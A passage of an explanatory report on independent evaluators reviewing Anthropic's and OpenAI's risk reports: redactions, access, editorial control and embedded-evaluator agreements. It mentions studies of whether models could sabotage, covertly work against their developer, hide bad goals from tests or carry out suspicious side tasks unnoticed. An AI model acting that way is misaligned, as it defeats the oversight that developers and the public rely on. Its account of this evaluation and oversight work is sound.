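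The review is mandatory only if the model is highly capable and the report is significantly redacted, and Anthropic largely controls whether both conditions hold. It decides whether a model is highly capable, so its July 2026 clarification that steady overall progress doesn't meet the research threshold also limits when it must commission a review. The decision about redactions is more widely shared, because the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each judge a report to be significantly redacted.

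The Trust can request a review of all or part of a Risk Report in any of the four cases, which is a useful safeguard if Anthropic is too slow to call a model highly capable. However, the review may be private, and Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether to publish it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Trust hadn't used this power by the time of the August 2026 Risk Report.

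### What reviewers concluded about redactions

METR has done most of the published reviews. It began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers sabotage by the company's models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the report as practice for possible future obligations. METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and written answers to its questions. It also interviewed key employees.

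In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. The public version had five redactions, and METR used the four questions above to assess them. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026):

- Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property. METR accepted those labels, although one passage contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive.
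- Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety. METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate.
- Publishing any of the five passages would have cost Anthropic something without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But Anthropic could have released part of one passage at little cost.
- The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

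This is fairly reassuring about the five redactions. It is weaker evidence about the other information the public didn't see, because Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers changed METR's assessment.

Anthropic scanned the tasks it used to train the model for any that might reward seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. This and other private information led METR to downgrade one of its objections from significant to minor.

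Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

This information had never been in the report, so its absence wasn't a redaction. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have included it. The public learned of it only because METR mentioned it.

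METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by this model was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR was more critical in its next review, which covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's policy didn't require this review because the company had concluded that Opus 4.6 was not at the threshold.

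METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who thought the chance was 45 percent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1 percent.

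Anthropic contacted the five people who had initially given a higher answer to ask what they meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But in private correspondence it told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. In an updated review, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct this.

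METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It also relied partly on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible accounts of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

METR had no specific redactions to assess this time, but the section still depended heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey. METR again didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. So although the March review suggests that the five passages Anthropic visibly removed were mostly reasonable omissions, neither review supports the broader conclusion that Anthropic publishes everything it reasonably could.

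METR began work on March 6 and sent Anthropic its finished reviews on April 27, 52 days later. It published them on May 8. If that review time is typical, 30 days is optimistic for reviewing even one section of a Risk Report.

Some later reviews have covered a single section of a report. METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report separately, publishing its review of the section on misalignment on October 20 and its review of the section on automated research on November 5. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the section on chemical and biological weapons.

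Reviewers can also assess redactions at several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, which is a useful assurance for readers who trust METR.

### Access and redaction in the Hugging Face investigation

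Investigating an incident is harder than reviewing a finished report, because the reviewer may not know which records exist. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate what its agents had done. The details of their access come from Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which describes the two organisations' report.

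METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They told OpenAI about gaps they noticed in the data, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the final visit. If they had stopped after two days, they would have written their report without the more complete set.

OpenAI may have provided the transcripts late because it had trouble finding and assembling the records, so the delay doesn't show that it was hiding anything. But outsiders depend on the company for the records, and the investigators discovered this problem because they had the skill to notice that something was missing and the time to go back.

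OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from this, the report still contained everything that mattered to their conclusions. Both groups stood by the findings and spoke well of the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

Unusually, the reviewers also admitted that they worried a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this worry influenced their judgement calls when they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been different. Changes of emphasis can matter even if every fact survives, because readers give more weight to a finding in the summary than to one on page forty.

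The admission makes METR and Redwood more credible, not less. Other evaluators presumably feel the same pressure, and many may not mention it.

### The dispute over editorial control

An embedded evaluator is an external reviewer whose staff work inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said such evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said embedded evaluators should have "editorial independence".

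Reuters reported on October 13 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations. The two people said both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as October 5. One person said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

The companies disputed parts of this:

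- Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them.
- OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

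Anthropic's answer confirms part of the story, because a right to approve a new firm's report is a form of editorial control. Earlier reviews make the story more plausible. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's May review, although it neither blocked the review nor redacted anything. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it. Both were ordinary evaluations rather than embedded ones, but they show that the companies were used to having this kind of control over what reviewers published.

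#### Protection against leaks

The companies worried that an evaluator might take valuable information to a competitor. One of Reuters' sources said the companies had discussed having their employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Companies have reason to worry that sharing unpublished information with outside reviewers could expose trade secrets. An embedded evaluator may see training methods that a rival would pay a lot to know, and evaluators can be targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they obtained nothing sensitive.

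Some of the proposed protections could still make an evaluation worse. An employee who thinks a safety test was rushed is less likely to say so while a colleague takes notes. A ban on working at two companies at once would be fairly harmless for individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, METR couldn't easily produce a comparison like its report on four companies. Each of the few qualified evaluators would also have to choose one company to work with at a time.

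#### The evaluators' letter

In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

The letter also argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's choice of Faculty as its first embedded evaluator seems to conflict with this. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic also funds the evaluation directly.

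Faculty may still do excellent work. Its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical. But if the evaluation goes badly for Anthropic, Accenture has more to lose than a nonprofit that pays its own costs. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of Risk Reports wouldn't clearly exclude a firm like Faculty, since they warn against firms that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies.

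#### The White House Accord

In late September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of the four safety measures in the one-page document. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Reuters reported in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

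The signatories didn't agree on how the evaluations should work. As Reuters describes the accord, a company could apparently choose a friendly evaluator, limit what the evaluator sees and approve its report, and still claim to have had an independent evaluation. The dispute was about how evaluators are chosen, what they can see and who approves their reports.

### What the companies had agreed by December 2026

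On October 15, two days after Reuters reported the dispute, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that was much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted content.

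METR's researchers don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks. But Anthropic's agreement with METR is voluntary, while a bank can't choose its inspectors or end the arrangement.

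Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. SecureBio is in the lowest, so Anthropic can still block publication of its review of the weapons chapter.

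OpenAI signed its agreements on November 16, with METR and three other organisations. The terms vary by evaluator, as Mowshowitz describes in a post by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator | Task | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months on whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
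| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

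Apollo's terms with OpenAI are unusually specific about staff interviews. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which may be the most important gap when it comes to holding a company to its framework.

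Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked why this was necessary after Altman's pledge. The three knew the process well from their close involvement in the Hugging Face investigation, but they may also have had reasons to resent the company. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and plans a second, longer assessment by Transluce in early 2027.

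By December, embedded evaluators had better terms than most outside reviewers had in the spring, but there was no common standard. METR couldn't get the same scope at OpenAI as at Anthropic, and SecureBio couldn't get the publication rights that METR had from the same company.

### How much a reader can rely on a reviewer

The survey of sixteen employees is good evidence that outside reviewers are worth having. A reader of the public report could have worked out that a small survey was weak evidence, but could not have known that one person had never answered the question. METR discovered and published this, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

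Reviewers can also provide independent support for a company's claims. When Anthropic writes that it removed a passage to protect intellectual property, a sceptic has no reason to believe it. METR read the removed passages and mostly agreed, and its agreement is more credible because it had criticised other parts of the same report.

A reviewer can vouch only for the material it saw, which for METR's assessment of redactions was the five marked passages, not every record behind the report. A review is much more informative if the reviewer lists what it asked for and didn't receive. In October, METR proposed that developers should be transparent about limits on access and allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

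Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them again. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. Funding is a separate and probably easier problem. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to lose a contract, but donors can't give it access to OpenAI's transcripts. Approval by Anthropic's Trust helps a little, since the Trust isn't responsible for selling the product. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but developers there will still hire their own auditors.

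**Confidentiality contracts.** Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators can't publish confidential information in their reports without the company's consent. Such terms are normal in business and often necessary, but a company can label embarrassing facts confidential as well as valuable ones. Giving evaluators the right to dispute redactions in public makes that riskier for the company.

A veto does more damage than redactions, because the public may never learn that the blocked review existed. Suppose that Alder, the invented company, commissions ten reviews, six favourable and four critical. If it vetoes three of the critical ones, the public sees seven reviews, of which six (86 percent) are favourable. The overall impression would be wrong even if every published review were honest.

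Anthropic reduced this problem in the spring by letting METR say publicly, throughout the review, that it was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have known to ask why. A company that insists on a veto could at least allow the same disclosure, which would reveal no trade secrets.
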